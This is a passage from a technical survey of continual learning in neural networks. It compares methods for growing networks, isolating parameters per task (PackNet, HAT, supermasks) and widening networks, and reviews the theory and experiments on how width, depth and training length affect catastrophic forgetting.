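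On ten scrambled-digit tasks, Li and colleagues started their own network with 300 units in the first hidden layer and gave most of the competing networks 3,000. In principle, the wider networks had room for the same structure the search could build.

| Method | Average accuracy after ten tasks | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide fixed network, no protection | 72.51% | 3.35 |
| Wide fixed network with elastic weight consolidation | 96.75% | 3.35 |
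| Wide fixed network with a learned mask per task (HAT) | 97.98% | 3.46 |
| Progressive network | 97.81% | 3.05 |
| Yoon and colleagues' expandable network | 97.71% | 3.53 |
| Learn to Grow, reused layers frozen | 98.46% | 2.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that gradient descent has trouble finding a good structure even when the network has room for it. The first two rows support this, but those networks use the same weights for every task, while the searched network has a separate first layer for each task and needs the task's identity to select the right one. HAT also uses the task's identity, and it came within half a percentage point of the searched network without growing.

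On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the search reached 76.21% accuracy with 6.86 million parameters when the reused layers could change slightly under a penalty. The best of six other methods, with networks of similar size, reached 74.52%.

Li and colleagues also trained on ten varied image collections, starting with ImageNet. Their search averaged 77.68% accuracy with 14.46 million parameters, while ten separate networks averaged 71.70% with 58.96 million. Putting an adapter on every layer, which requires no search, averaged 76.02% with 12.50 million. The search was 1.66 points more accurate than this and used 16% more parameters.

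The result also depends on $\beta$. A value ten times lower produced a network with 26.49 million parameters and 76.97% accuracy, while a value ten times higher produced one with 7.34 million parameters and 74.20% accuracy. The designer no longer sets a threshold for growth but still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against the number of parameters.

*CHEEM* (2023) applies a similar search to image transformers and adds the option of skipping a layer's computation. Its guided search reached about the same average accuracy as a search that tried options uniformly at random. But in ViT-Base, a standard model, the guided search increased the parameters by only 0.25%, compared with 5.89% for the random search.

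### Searching over a whole sequence of tasks

A search that handles one task at a time may make a choice that hurts later tasks. Shaikh and Sinha (2020), in *Learn to Bind and Grow Neural Structures*, reduce the choices enough to search over the whole sequence of tasks. When a task arrives, they train a separate network on it and compare that network's features, layer by layer, with those of the networks for earlier tasks. The more the features differ, the higher the layer's conflict score. The new task then "binds" to the earlier task with the least conflict, meaning it starts by sharing all of that task's layers.

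The method converts the conflict scores into fractions that add up to 1, then copies and retrains the smallest set of layers whose fractions add up to more than a number $\delta$, the grow coefficient. If three layers have fractions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\delta = 0.7$, the new task gets its own versions of the first two and shares the third. This one number, set for each task, covers everything from full sharing to a separate network, provided that the conflict scores rank the layers correctly.

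Shaikh and Sinha propose choosing these numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. But they ran NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that recombines the best earlier candidates into new ones, to find a good balance between accuracy and size. They fixed the task order, used one $\delta$ for all tasks and ran 20 trials on CIFAR-100. Each trial took about 11 minutes on one GPU, so the whole search took less than four hours.

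The most accurate network had $\delta = 0.8$. At about 0.95, almost every layer was copied for every task, and the network was more than twice as large and less accurate. At $\delta = 0.55$, the network had fewer than 10 million parameters and still did slightly better than separate networks on Shaikh and Sinha's measure of average gain. Overall, the method was about as accurate as Learn to Grow but used more parameters. Shaikh and Sinha left out fixed networks, saying earlier work had already shown them to be worse.

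Each trial trains on the entire sequence again, so this search works only if the data for all the tasks stays available. That removes the main restriction of continual learning. *SEAL* (2025) searches jointly for a starting network and a plan for expanding it, by running each candidate through a dataset split into a chosen number of parts. This avoids a new search for every part, but the designer also needs data in advance, in this case representative data before the stream begins.

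### Scoring growth without training candidates

A search can use less compute by training fewer candidates on less data. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* (2026) compares the current network only with its neighbours, such as networks with slightly wider or narrower layers. It trains each from random weights on a random subset of the data, then repeats the comparison from the best one.

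Other methods score possible growth without training candidates. The simplest scores use the gradient, because changing the weights of a layer with a large gradient can reduce the loss quickly, at least at first. Adding the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as a weight moves, makes the estimate more accurate. For one weight with gradient $g$ and curvature $h$, the best single step lowers the loss by about $g^2/(2h)$. If two weights have a gradient of 1 but curvatures of 1 and 10, their best steps lower the loss by about 0.5 and 0.05, although a score based on the gradient alone would rate the two weights equally.

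Jin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ROOTS*, object that such scores are a poor guide to the value of a new unit, whose weights will change quickly once it starts training. Their method instead estimates how much the existing units in each part of the network have contributed to reducing the loss. Let $P$ be the weights of one part and $R$ all the other weights. Write $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_R$ for the squared lengths of their gradients, and $C_{PP}$, $C_{RR}$ and $C_{PR}$ for the curvature along those gradients and between them. The credit for $P$ is

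$$D = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big(\alpha_P - \frac{C_{PR}}{C_{RR}}\,\alpha_R\big)^2}{C_{PP} - \frac{C_{PR}^2}{C_{RR}}}.$$

The terms with $C_{PR}$ subtract the improvement the rest of the network could achieve without $P$. For a single weight with $C_{PR} = 0$, the formula reduces to $g^2/2h$.

The method uses gradients that ordinary training already computes. Jin and colleagues combine the gradients from four consecutive batches, because squaring one batch's noisy gradient would overstate the credit of wide layers. To choose where to grow, they divide each part's credit by its number of units and multiply by the number of units the budget allows them to add there. Suppose part A has a credit of 0.06, 30 units and room for 4 more, and part B has a credit of 0.04, 10 units and room for 3 more. A scores 0.008 and B scores 0.012, so B grows. The rule assumes that new units will become as useful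 as the old ones.

Jin and colleagues tested ROOTS on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and limited the number of arithmetic operations the network could use. The standard network reached 66.2% accuracy, growth in random places 66.4% and ROOTS 67.4%. Two earlier scoring methods, one based on gradients and one on curvature, did worse than random growth, at 64.1% and 62.6%. A version of ROOTS without curvature was as accurate as the full one but usually needed many more parameters.

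The whole process took at most about as long as one ordinary training run. However, the networks saw the same data throughout, so the experiment did not measure forgetting or the response to new concepts.

### Putting a price on width, depth and time

Gradient descent can also choose a network's size while it learns the task. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, use a network that processes each image in several passes and minimise

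$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{breadth}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{depth}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{time}},$$

where each $\lambda$ sets the price of one resource. To calculate the cost of breadth, they rank a layer's channels by the size of their weights and penalise each in proportion to the fourth power of its rank. The penalty rate for the 48th channel is thus 16 times that for the 24th, which pushes the weaker channels towards zero. The cost of depth similarly rises with a layer's position, and the cost of time depends on how many passes the network relies on.

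The researchers trained over a thousand networks this way. Among those with at least 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the most efficient ranged from 7 to 40 channels per layer, from 2 to 6 layers and from 1.1 to 4.9 passes. Raising the penalty on time lowered accuracy only from 88% to 85% when channels and layers carried no penalty, but from 54% to 38% when they were heavily penalized. Extra passes could partly make up for missing units.

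Despite the word "growing" in the title, the network starts at full size, with 6 layers of 48 channels, and the penalties shrink it. This avoids training separate candidates for each setting of the penalties, but every training run needs enough compute for the full network. In continual learning, the unused channels could serve as spare capacity for later tasks, but Butkus and colleagues did not test this because they trained each network on a single dataset.

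### Structure or size

It is hard to tell whether these gains come from choosing the right structure or just from having more parameters. On scrambled digits, structure clearly matters. Li and colleagues' search gave every task a new first layer and reused the rest, as expected when only the arrangement of the pixels changes. Putting the new weights in the second or third layer instead gave worse results. But since the search made the same choice every time, an engineer could have searched once and reused the result, or guessed the pattern without searching.

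On CIFAR-100 the evidence is less clear. Li and colleagues' search gave every task a new final convolutional layer and reused the earlier ones. Shaikh and Sinha, with the same kind of network, found nearly the opposite: most tasks got their own first two layers and shared the upper ones. Both reached similar accuracy, so where the network grows may matter less than either result alone suggests. Shaikh and Sinha got much worse results when they chose the layers at random, but they also chose the earlier task to build on at random, so the test doesn't show which of the two choices made the results worse.

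Jin and colleagues separated structure from size more directly by keeping the final structure that ROOTS found, resetting its weights and training it from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the grown network and 66.2% for the standard one, so most of the gain came from the structure rather than the growing process. The gain was small, however, and an exhaustive comparison of layer widths on CIFAR-100 suggests that there was little more to gain. The best widths within the standard network's budget reached 70.55%, against 69.82% for the standard widths. Both tests used ordinary training on a fixed dataset, where no layer has to retain old knowledge, so structure could matter more in continual learning.

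Xu and Zhu, Li and colleagues, and Shaikh and Sinha all tested their methods on no more than ten tasks. In Li and colleagues' method, a layer that gets a new version for every task would have 100 versions after 100 tasks, and the search would have to compute 201 options for it at once. They suggest limiting the number of options, but did not need to do so in their tests. The networks were also small. Li and colleagues' largest had 26.49 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Twenty trials of 11 minutes each take less than four hours, but for a model that costs millions of dollars to retrain, even a few full trials would cost more than most developers could justify.

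## How can a large fixed network learn something new without growing?

If a network starts out large enough, its designer doesn't have to search for places to add units. The designer can set weights aside for each task or rely on gradient descent to leave old knowledge mostly alone. The first approach, called parameter isolation, gives each task its own subset of weights and protects that subset afterwards. The result resembles the masked wide network that computes the same thing as a progressive network, except that parameter isolation picks each task's weights during or after training instead of in advance.

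### Pruning to make room

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, rely on the fact that a trained network can usually lose at least half its weights with little damage. For each task, their method takes four steps:

1. Train all the weights that no earlier task owns. The earlier tasks' weights take part in the computation but stay fixed.
2. In every layer, sort the newly trained weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
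3. Retrain the surviving new weights briefly, because pruning lowers accuracy.
4. Freeze the survivors. The zeroed weights are free for the next task.

At test time the user names the task, and the method switches off every weight that belongs to a later task. The network then computes exactly what it computed when it finished learning the named task. For each weight, the method stores the number of the task that first used it. With four tasks this takes 2 bits per weight, compared with the 32 bits that the weight itself usually occupies.

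Mallya and Lazebnik started with VGG-16, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and added datasets of birds, cars and flowers. They pruned 75% of each added task's weights and compared two pruning rates for ImageNet. The table shows errors, averaged over the possible orders of the added tasks.

| Task | New output layer only | ImageNet pruned by 50% | ImageNet pruned by 75% | Separate networks |
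|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 24.95% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 15.75% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 9.75% | 8.65% |
| Total size | 562 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

Pruning more of the weights trained on ImageNet raised the ImageNet error by 1.54 percentage points and lowered the error on cars by 2.33. The designer therefore has to decide how much to prune from the first task before knowing how much capacity later tasks will need.

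The method doesn't suit the class-incremental setting because each task needs a different mask, so the network cannot answer all tasks in one pass. Removing whole filters instead of single weights would make a single pass possible, but Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters without badly hurting performance on ImageNet. Most of those filters were in the top layers, and the network had room for only one more task.

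### How fast the room runs out

Suppose each task keeps a quarter of the weights that are still free. The free share after $k$ tasks is $0.75^k$, which is 24% after five tasks and 6% after ten. The first task gets 25% of the weights and the tenth gets 1.9%.

The same thing happened in VGG-16, which has about 134 million weights in the layers that the tasks share. Pruning half of them after training on ImageNet left 67 million free. The next task kept 16.75 million of those and left 50.25 million, and the one after that kept about 13 million and left about 37 million. The error on the cars task was 16.00% when it was added first, 18.34% when it was added second and 19.91% when it was added third.

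A new task may need only a small share of the weights if the old weights are useful, since it can use those too. When Mallya and Lazebnik gave a new task only 5% of the network, a tenth of the free half, the error rose from 15.75% to 17.84% on cars and from 24.13% to 24.72% on birds. The tasks all used photographs, so features learned on ImageNet probably helped. Training free weights only in the top layers worked much worse than also training those in the image-filter layers.

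### Learning which units to use

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training choose the units, so they don't need a separate pruning step. Their method, HAT, came within half a percentage point of Li and colleagues' searched network on scrambled digits.

Each unit has one trainable number $e$ per task, and the method multiplies the unit's output by $a = \sigma(se)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start of each pass through the data, $s$ is close to zero, so every unit is about half on. It then rises to 400, which pushes each $a$ towards 0 or 1. After the task, the method records for each unit the largest $a$ that any task so far has given it. When a later task trains the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the method replaces its gradient $g_{ij}$ with

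$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\big]\, g_{ij}.$$

A weight is frozen only if earlier tasks use the units at both ends. A weight from an unused unit into a used one can still change without affecting earlier tasks, because the mask sets the unused unit's output to zero whenever the network performs one of them.

A penalty limits how many unused units each new task takes. It equals the share of unused units that the task uses, multiplied by a constant $c$. Units already used by earlier tasks add nothing to the penalty. For example, suppose a layer has 100 units and earlier tasks use 40 of them. If the new task uses 50 units, including 30 of the old ones, it takes 20 of the 60 unused units. That is a share of 0.33, so with $c = 0.75$ the penalty adds 0.25 to the loss.

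Serrà and colleagues trained networks of 7.1 million parameters on eight image datasets in random order. Their score is 0 if a network does as well as one trained on all the datasets together, and −1 if it does no better than guessing. Their method, HAT, scored −0.06, a progressive network −0.11, elastic weight consolidation −0.25 and ordinary training −0.66. They attribute the progressive network's lower score to the fixed number of weights it gives each task, whereas HAT uses more or fewer depending on the task.

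HAT also runs out of room. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a network with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units on 50 scrambled-digit tasks. HAT had a slight lead until about the eighth task, when it had almost no free weights left and its average accuracy dropped sharply.

Their remedy is to let frozen weights change a little. If $u$ is the number of earlier tasks that use a weight, the method multiplies the weight's gradient by $r/(u+r)$, where $r$ grows as the network fills up but never exceeds $10^{-5}$ in their experiments. A weight that one task uses then gets at most about a hundred-thousandth of its normal gradient, and a weight that five tasks use gets a fifth of that. After 20 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 67.64% to 79.90%. Accuracy on new tasks was 2.49 points below that of a fresh network, compared with 30.54 points below for HAT, but accuracy on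 earlier tasks fell by an average of 14.68 points, compared with 0.11 for HAT. The weights may have changed more than the multipliers suggest, because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size.

### Adding units only when the network is full

*CNNs Sparsification and Expansion for Continual Learning*, by Tousside, Frochte and Meisen, describes another method, SECL, which expands a network when it is full. SECL uses a penalty to encourage each task to use few filters. It then measures how much each filter's output varies over the training images and treats filters with high variation as important. It penalizes later tasks for changing those filters and leaves the rest available.

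The network expands only when the share of important filters passes a preset threshold, and only in layers with too few free filters. Connections from new filters into important old ones could change what the old filters compute, so another penalty keeps those connections small. Without this penalty, average accuracy on 25 small ImageNet tasks fell from 87.75% to 75.1%, and without the penalty that encourages few filters, it fell to 64.7%. The network has a separate output layer for each task, so the user has to specify which task an input belongs to.

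Tousside and colleagues tested the expansion by starting with a deliberately small network. It filled up at the 9th of 11 tasks on one benchmark, the 15th of 20 on another and the 17th of 25 on a third. With the threshold, the method made a growth decision only when the network ran out of room, rather than at every task. A filter whose output varies a lot may not matter to the task, however, so the method could expand too early.

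### Masks over weights that never change

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, avoid using up weights by keeping a network's random initial weights $W$ fixed. For each task they train a mask $M$ that keeps some connections and removes the rest, so the network computes $f(x, W \odot M)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its mask value, 0 or 1. A network with $p$ weights has $2^p$ possible masks, and earlier research had found that some masks let a network with random weights perform well on difficult tasks. Training a new mask changes neither the weights nor the old masks, so it cannot cause forgetting.

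The list of masks still grows. At one bit per weight, 32 masks take as much space as one set of ordinary 32-bit weights, and 2,500 masks take 78 times as much. Wortsman and colleagues save space by making the masks sparse and by storing the random seed that generates the weights instead of the weights themselves. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks of ten classes, their most accurate version reached 89.58% accuracy with 195 MB, compared with 92.55% and 10,223 MB for 100 separate networks. A smaller version reached 86.37% with 65.5 MB, less than the 102 MB of a single ordinary network.

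These results assume that the user names the task. Otherwise, the method has to choose the mask from the input alone. It mixes all $k$ masks in equal parts and computes the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It then picks the mask whose share, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest. This takes one gradient calculation however many masks there are. Wortsman and colleagues trained a small network on 2,500 scrambled-digit tasks, with 25,000 classes in all, and used this method to choose the mask from a single image. In a version without task labels during training, the method creates a new mask when no existing one stands out, much as Wang, Lu and colleagues add an adapter when the inputs look new.

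The approach worked because the scrambled-digit tasks were uniform and easy to tell apart. Wortsman and colleagues report that on harder, less uniform problems, the method can pick the wrong mask when the network is overconfident with it. Masks also leave the random weights unchanged, so a task may need a larger network than it would with trained weights.

### Reserving nothing

Ordinary training uses no masks, so it changes every weight with a nonzero gradient. In the one-step formula of Mirzadeh and colleagues, the damage to old knowledge depends on the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. If the absolute value of this product stays at or below $\epsilon/\eta$ near the current weights, one step of size $\eta$ raises the old loss by at most $\epsilon$, so nearly perpendicular gradients do little damage.

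Two random directions are more likely to be nearly at right angles when there are more dimensions. The squared cosine of the angle between two independent random directions in $p$ dimensions averages $1/p$, because a direction's squared cosines with the $p$ axes add up to 1 and each has the same average. A typical cosine is therefore about 0.1 (84 degrees) for $p = 100$ and 0.01 (89.4 degrees) for $p = 10{,}000$.

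The gradients of two real tasks are not random, so the number of weights is not enough to predict the angle between them. In the network that learned dogs and then goats, the gradient for each animal is its error times the outputs of the hidden units, which are (1, 0) for dogs and (1, 1) for goats. The cosine between these is 0.71. Replacing each unit with ten copies gives the network ten times as many weights but leaves the cosine at 0.71.

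Extra units reduce interference when they make the network's representations of old and new inputs more different. If 100 added units respond only to goats, a single step that corrects the score for goats changes 102 weights, and the score for dogs falls from 1 to 0.99. But if the 100 added units respond to both animals, the same correction lowers the score for dogs to 0.01.

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the angles between the gradient at the end of the first task and the gradients at the end of later tasks in image networks of different widths. Wider networks had angles closer to 90 degrees and forgot less. This is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because the formula applies only when both gradients are taken at nearly the same weights, and they took each one at the end of its own task. They also found that the first gradient on a new task had more entries near zero in wider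 networks, so the new task needed large changes to fewer weights.

### Over-parameterised linear regression

Theorists can calculate the interference exactly when the model is linear, predicting $w \cdot x$ with one weight per input feature. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) cites a line of such work, including papers by Evron and colleagues (2022), Goldfarb and Hand (2023) and Lin and colleagues (2023). The central assumption of this work is that a single set of weights, $w^*$, fits the data of every task. The simplest case also assumes more weights than examples, $p > n$, and training that continues until the model fits the current task exactly.

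The gradient for one example is its error times its input, so every update is a combination of the $n$ new inputs. The weights can move only within the $n$-dimensional space that these inputs span. Let $P$ be the projection onto that space, which keeps the part of a vector inside it and discards the rest. Training then ends at

$$w' - w^* = (I - P)(w - w^*).$$

Training removes the part of the remaining error that lies in the space spanned by the new inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. The distance to $w^*$ therefore never increases, whatever the order of the tasks. The model can still get worse on old examples, because the removed part may have been cancelling another part of the error on those inputs.

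If an old direction is unrelated to the new inputs, as with the input of a randomly drawn old example, then on average a share $n/p$ of its squared length lies inside the space that the new task can change. With 100 examples, this share is 10% for 1,000 weights and 1% for 10,000 weights.

The average damage to an old task is smaller still. Suppose a model with $p$ weights has fitted $n = 100$ old examples exactly and then fits 100 unrelated new ones. The squared size of the update is about $n/p$ of the remaining squared error, and only about $n/p$ of that lies in directions that affect the old examples. With 1,000 weights, about 0.9% of the remaining squared error reappears in those directions, and with 10,000 weights, about 0.01% does.

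The larger model has also learned less. If the inputs point in random directions, fitting the first 100 examples removes only 10% of the squared distance to $w^*$ with 1,000 weights, and 1% with 10,000. Both models fit their training examples perfectly, but the larger one would predict new examples less accurately. Real inputs are concentrated in far fewer directions than a large network has weights. This helps a model generalise from few examples, but it also makes different tasks overlap more than the estimate $n/p$.

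The theory also barely applies to a changed rule, such as the new tax threshold, because no single $w^*$ fits both the old and new answers to the same input.

### Lazy and rich training

The linear results apply to a neural network only if it behaves like a linear model during training. A network does so if its weights stay close to their starting values $w_0$, so that

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

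The gradient $\nabla_w f(x; w_0)$ then serves as a fixed list of features for the input $x$, and training only adjusts how much each feature contributes to the output. This is called lazy training, or the kernel regime. In rich training, or feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the features substantially.

A wide network can be lazy because each weight needs to change only slightly. Suppose the network adds up the outputs of $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt m$. To change the final output by 1, each unit's output has to change by only about $1/\sqrt m$, since $m$ changes of that size add up to $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives 1. That is about 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000, so the features of a very wide network hardly change. But width alone doesn't make a network lazy, because if the network divides by $m$ instead, each unit's output has to change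 by about 1 at any width.

Mirzadeh and colleagues link laziness to forgetting through the distance the weights move during training. They show that while a network learns a new task, its loss on the old task rises by at most that distance times the largest gradient of the old loss within that distance. In their image networks, wider versions moved a shorter distance relative to their size.

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, bound how far a network's outputs on an old task can drift. If the relative distance the weights move shrinks with width $W$ as $W^{-\beta}$, then so does the bound. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of tasks learned since, and exponentially with depth. They cite experiments to support the assumption that the distance shrinks this way, but do not prove it. In their own networks, they estimated $\beta$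 as 0.311 on rotated digits and 0.12 on rotated pictures of clothing. With those values, doubling the width lowers the bound by 19% and 8% respectively, so each further reduction takes more units than the last.

The bound of Taheri and colleagues comes from an analysis of gradient descent itself. They study a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, trained for a limited number of steps on each of $K$ tasks. In each task, points in $d$ dimensions form four clusters, two for each label, which no straight line can separate. The clusters of different tasks lie at right angles to each other. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the rise in the training loss of task $k$ by the end is at most of the order of

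$$\eta T\sqrt{K-k}\,\left(\frac{1}{d\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{d^2}\right) + \frac{(\eta T K)^2}{\sqrt m},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps per task, $n$ the number of examples per task and $m$ the number of hidden units. Only the last term depends on width, and halving it takes four times as many units. The part before it remains however wide the network is.

The bound also gets smaller when later tasks have more examples, whereas in the linear case more new examples disturb more of the old directions. The results differ because of how long training lasts. A linear model that fits every example exactly has to fit each one's quirks, and every quirk uses up another direction. Taheri and colleagues stop training early, so the update reflects an average over the examples. In a larger sample the quirks cancel out, leaving the new task's own pattern, which they assume is at right angles to the old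 ones.

Their guarantee requires a width on the order of $d^8K^4$. For two tasks in ten dimensions, that is about 1.6 billion hidden units, ignoring constant factors. They saw the same trends in much narrower networks, so the requirement probably comes more from the method of proof than from the width networks need.

They also show that in the lazy regime, a simple penalty on moving away from the old weights only reduces the step size, so using a smaller step size would give the same result. Over $T$ steps, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ reduces the effective step size from $\eta$ to $\eta\,\alpha_T/T$, where $\alpha_T = (1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T)/(\eta\lambda)$. With $\eta\lambda = 0.1$ and 20 steps, it is 44% of the original. This doesn't apply to elastic weight consolidation, which protects some weights more than others.

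There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to rich training. In a lazy network, the overlap between old and new inputs is fixed at the start, so training on goats affects the score for dogs only through features they already share. In a rich network, training on goats can also change the leg unit so that it responds mainly to hooves. The score for dogs then falls even if the weight on that unit stays the same, and no calculation based on the original features would predict the drop. Two tasks whose gradients start at right angles may also come to share units during training.

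Shared features can also help the old task, since training on the new task may improve a feature that both use. A lazy network largely rules this out because its features stay fixed. Taheri and colleagues leave rich training as an open problem and cite experiments by Graldi and colleagues (2024) in which extra width reduced forgetting only in the lazy regime.

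## Does making a network wider reduce forgetting?

The theory of lazy training implies that a wider network should forget less, with each doubling of the width helping less than the one before. Experiments on real image networks have found effects ranging from almost none to large. Much of this variation comes from differences in how long researchers trained the networks and how they scaled the outputs.

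### Opposite results from similar experiments

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied the width of three kinds of image network so that their parameter counts spanned about a tenfold range. Each network trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with 30 epochs (passes through the data) on each task, enough to fit all the training images. The wider networks were more accurate on each task, but they lost nearly the same percentage of their accuracy on the first task as the narrower ones did.

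Two years later, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained networks with two hidden layers on five versions of a digit dataset, each rotated further than the last, up to 90 degrees. They also trained WideResNets, image networks whose number of channels can be multiplied by a chosen factor, on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five classes. Every network trained for five epochs per task, with no method to reduce forgetting.

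| Tasks | Width | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Learning accuracy | Accuracy, all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 units | 65.9% | 36.9 | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| Rotated digits | 128 units | 70.8% | 31.5 | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Rotated digits | 512 units | 72.6% | 29.6 | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Rotated digits | 2,048 units | 75.2% | 26.7 | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ×1 | 47.1% | 37.3 | 81.1% | 81.4% |
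| CIFAR-100 | ×2 | 49.7% | 34.9 | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ×4 | 53.8% | 33.8 | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ×8 | 59.7% | 29.4 | 87.5% | 84.8% |

Learning accuracy rose with width, so learning less does not explain why the wide networks forgot less. The narrowest digit network has about 26,500 parameters and the widest has 5.8 million, 220 times as many. The widest forgot only 28% less, or about 5% less per doubling of the width. The widest WideResNet still ended 25 points below the accuracy it reached when trained on all the data at once.

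Replaying a small store of old data had a similar effect to widening the network. On the rotated digits, the wider networks without replay did about as well as, or better than, a 32-unit network that replayed from a store of 125 or 250 images. At one byte per pixel, 250 of these images take up about 0.2 MB, while the weights of the 2,048-unit network take up about 23 MB. Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that widening a network is an inefficient way to prevent forgetting. They also found that wider networks forgot less with replay as well, so the two methods can be combined.

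### Width against depth

Adding layers did not have the same effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones that had roughly the same number of parameters.

| Tasks | Depth | Width | Parameters | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 8 | 128 | 217,000 | 68.9% | 35.4 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 256 | 269,000 | 71.1% | 31.4 |
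| Rotated digits | 8 | 256 | 664,000 | 70.4% | 32.1 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 512 | 670,000 | 72.6% | 29.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | ×2 | 1.61 million | 46.6% | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | ×4 | 1.69 million | 53.8% | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | ×3 | 3.58 million | 49.4% | 36.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | ×8 | 3.72 million | 59.7% | 29.4 |

When trained on all the data at once, the two networks in each pair came within 0.7 points of each other in accuracy. The deep networks therefore had enough capacity for the tasks and lost accuracy only when they learned the tasks in sequence.

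Mirzadeh and colleagues explain this by the way gradients grow on their way back through the layers. If $g_l$ is the size of the gradient at the output of layer $l$ in a network of $K$ layers, and $\Lambda_i$ is the largest factor by which the weights of layer $i$ can stretch a vector, then

$$g_l \le g_K\,\Lambda_{l+1}\Lambda_{l+2}\cdots\Lambda_K.$$

The factors were above 1 in these networks, so the gradient can grow with every layer it passes through. During the fifth digit task, the gradient at the first layer was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one. A factor of 1.2 per layer over the six extra layers would be enough to produce that difference. Larger gradients move the early weights further from the values that suited the old tasks. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it shows how depth could cause forgetting but doesn't prove that it must.

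Other experiments only partly support this. Guha and Lakshman found that forgetting rose as the number of hidden layers increased from one to three on rotated pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, but changed too little to interpret on digits and house numbers. Beyond four layers it mostly fell again, because such deep networks no longer learned the tasks well. In *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), on navigation by smell, deeper networks beat wider, shallower ones in nearly every experiment. The paper suggests this is because there was little training data, and that with more data width would have helped too. The method also prunes connections, so the result may not apply to ordinary training.

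### Training for longer

The 2020 experiments that found no effect of width ran for 30 epochs per task, and the 2022 experiments that found a large effect ran for five. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether training time explains the difference. As the theory predicts, a shallow network trained on rotated digits forgot less as it got wider, and its weights moved less relative to their size. WideResNets forgot less with width only when they trained for a few epochs per task. When they trained to convergence on three photograph datasets, forgetting did not fall with width. Their weights still moved a long way, even at widths beyond those in common use.

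Wenger and colleagues attribute the benefit seen after short training mainly to low learning accuracy, because a network that never learned a task well has less accuracy to lose. If one network reaches 70% on a task and another reaches 90%, and both later fall to 50%, the first has forgotten 20 points and the second 40.

This can't be the whole explanation for the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, because learning accuracy rose with width in their experiments. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) suggest a fairer measure, which divides each drop in accuracy by the network's best accuracy on that task. A fall from 100% to 80% then counts as a loss of 20%, and a fall from 40% to 30% as a loss of 25%. A rough calculation from the CIFAR-100 averages gives a loss of 46% for the narrowest WideResNet and 34% for the widest. So width did reduce forgetting after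 five epochs, but the benefit did not last when training continued.

Longer training also increased forgetting in much simpler systems. Taheri and colleagues trained a small network on six artificial tasks and doubled the number of steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000. With more steps, the loss on the first task was lower right after the network learned it, but higher after the network learned all six. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes simulated electrical circuits that learn by adjusting their resistances. The number of nodes made little difference, but more training on a second task improved performance on that task and caused much more forgetting of the first. A large system trained for a fixed number of steps can therefore look resistant to forgetting only because it has not finished learning the new task.

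### How far widening helps

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested networks up to 2,048 units wide. Guha and Lakshman went up to 65,536 units, using networks with one hidden layer, five rotations of each image and five epochs per task.

| Hidden units | Digits: average accuracy | Digits: forgetting | Clothing: average accuracy | Clothing: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 56.3% | 37.7 | 37.7% | 46.0 |
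| 256 | 60.9% | 34.2 | 38.4% | 45.9 |
| 2,048 | 64.1% | 31.2 | 39.9% | 44.8 |
| 16,384 | 68.0% | 27.9 | 41.4% | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 69.6% | 26.7 | 42.0% | 44.6 |

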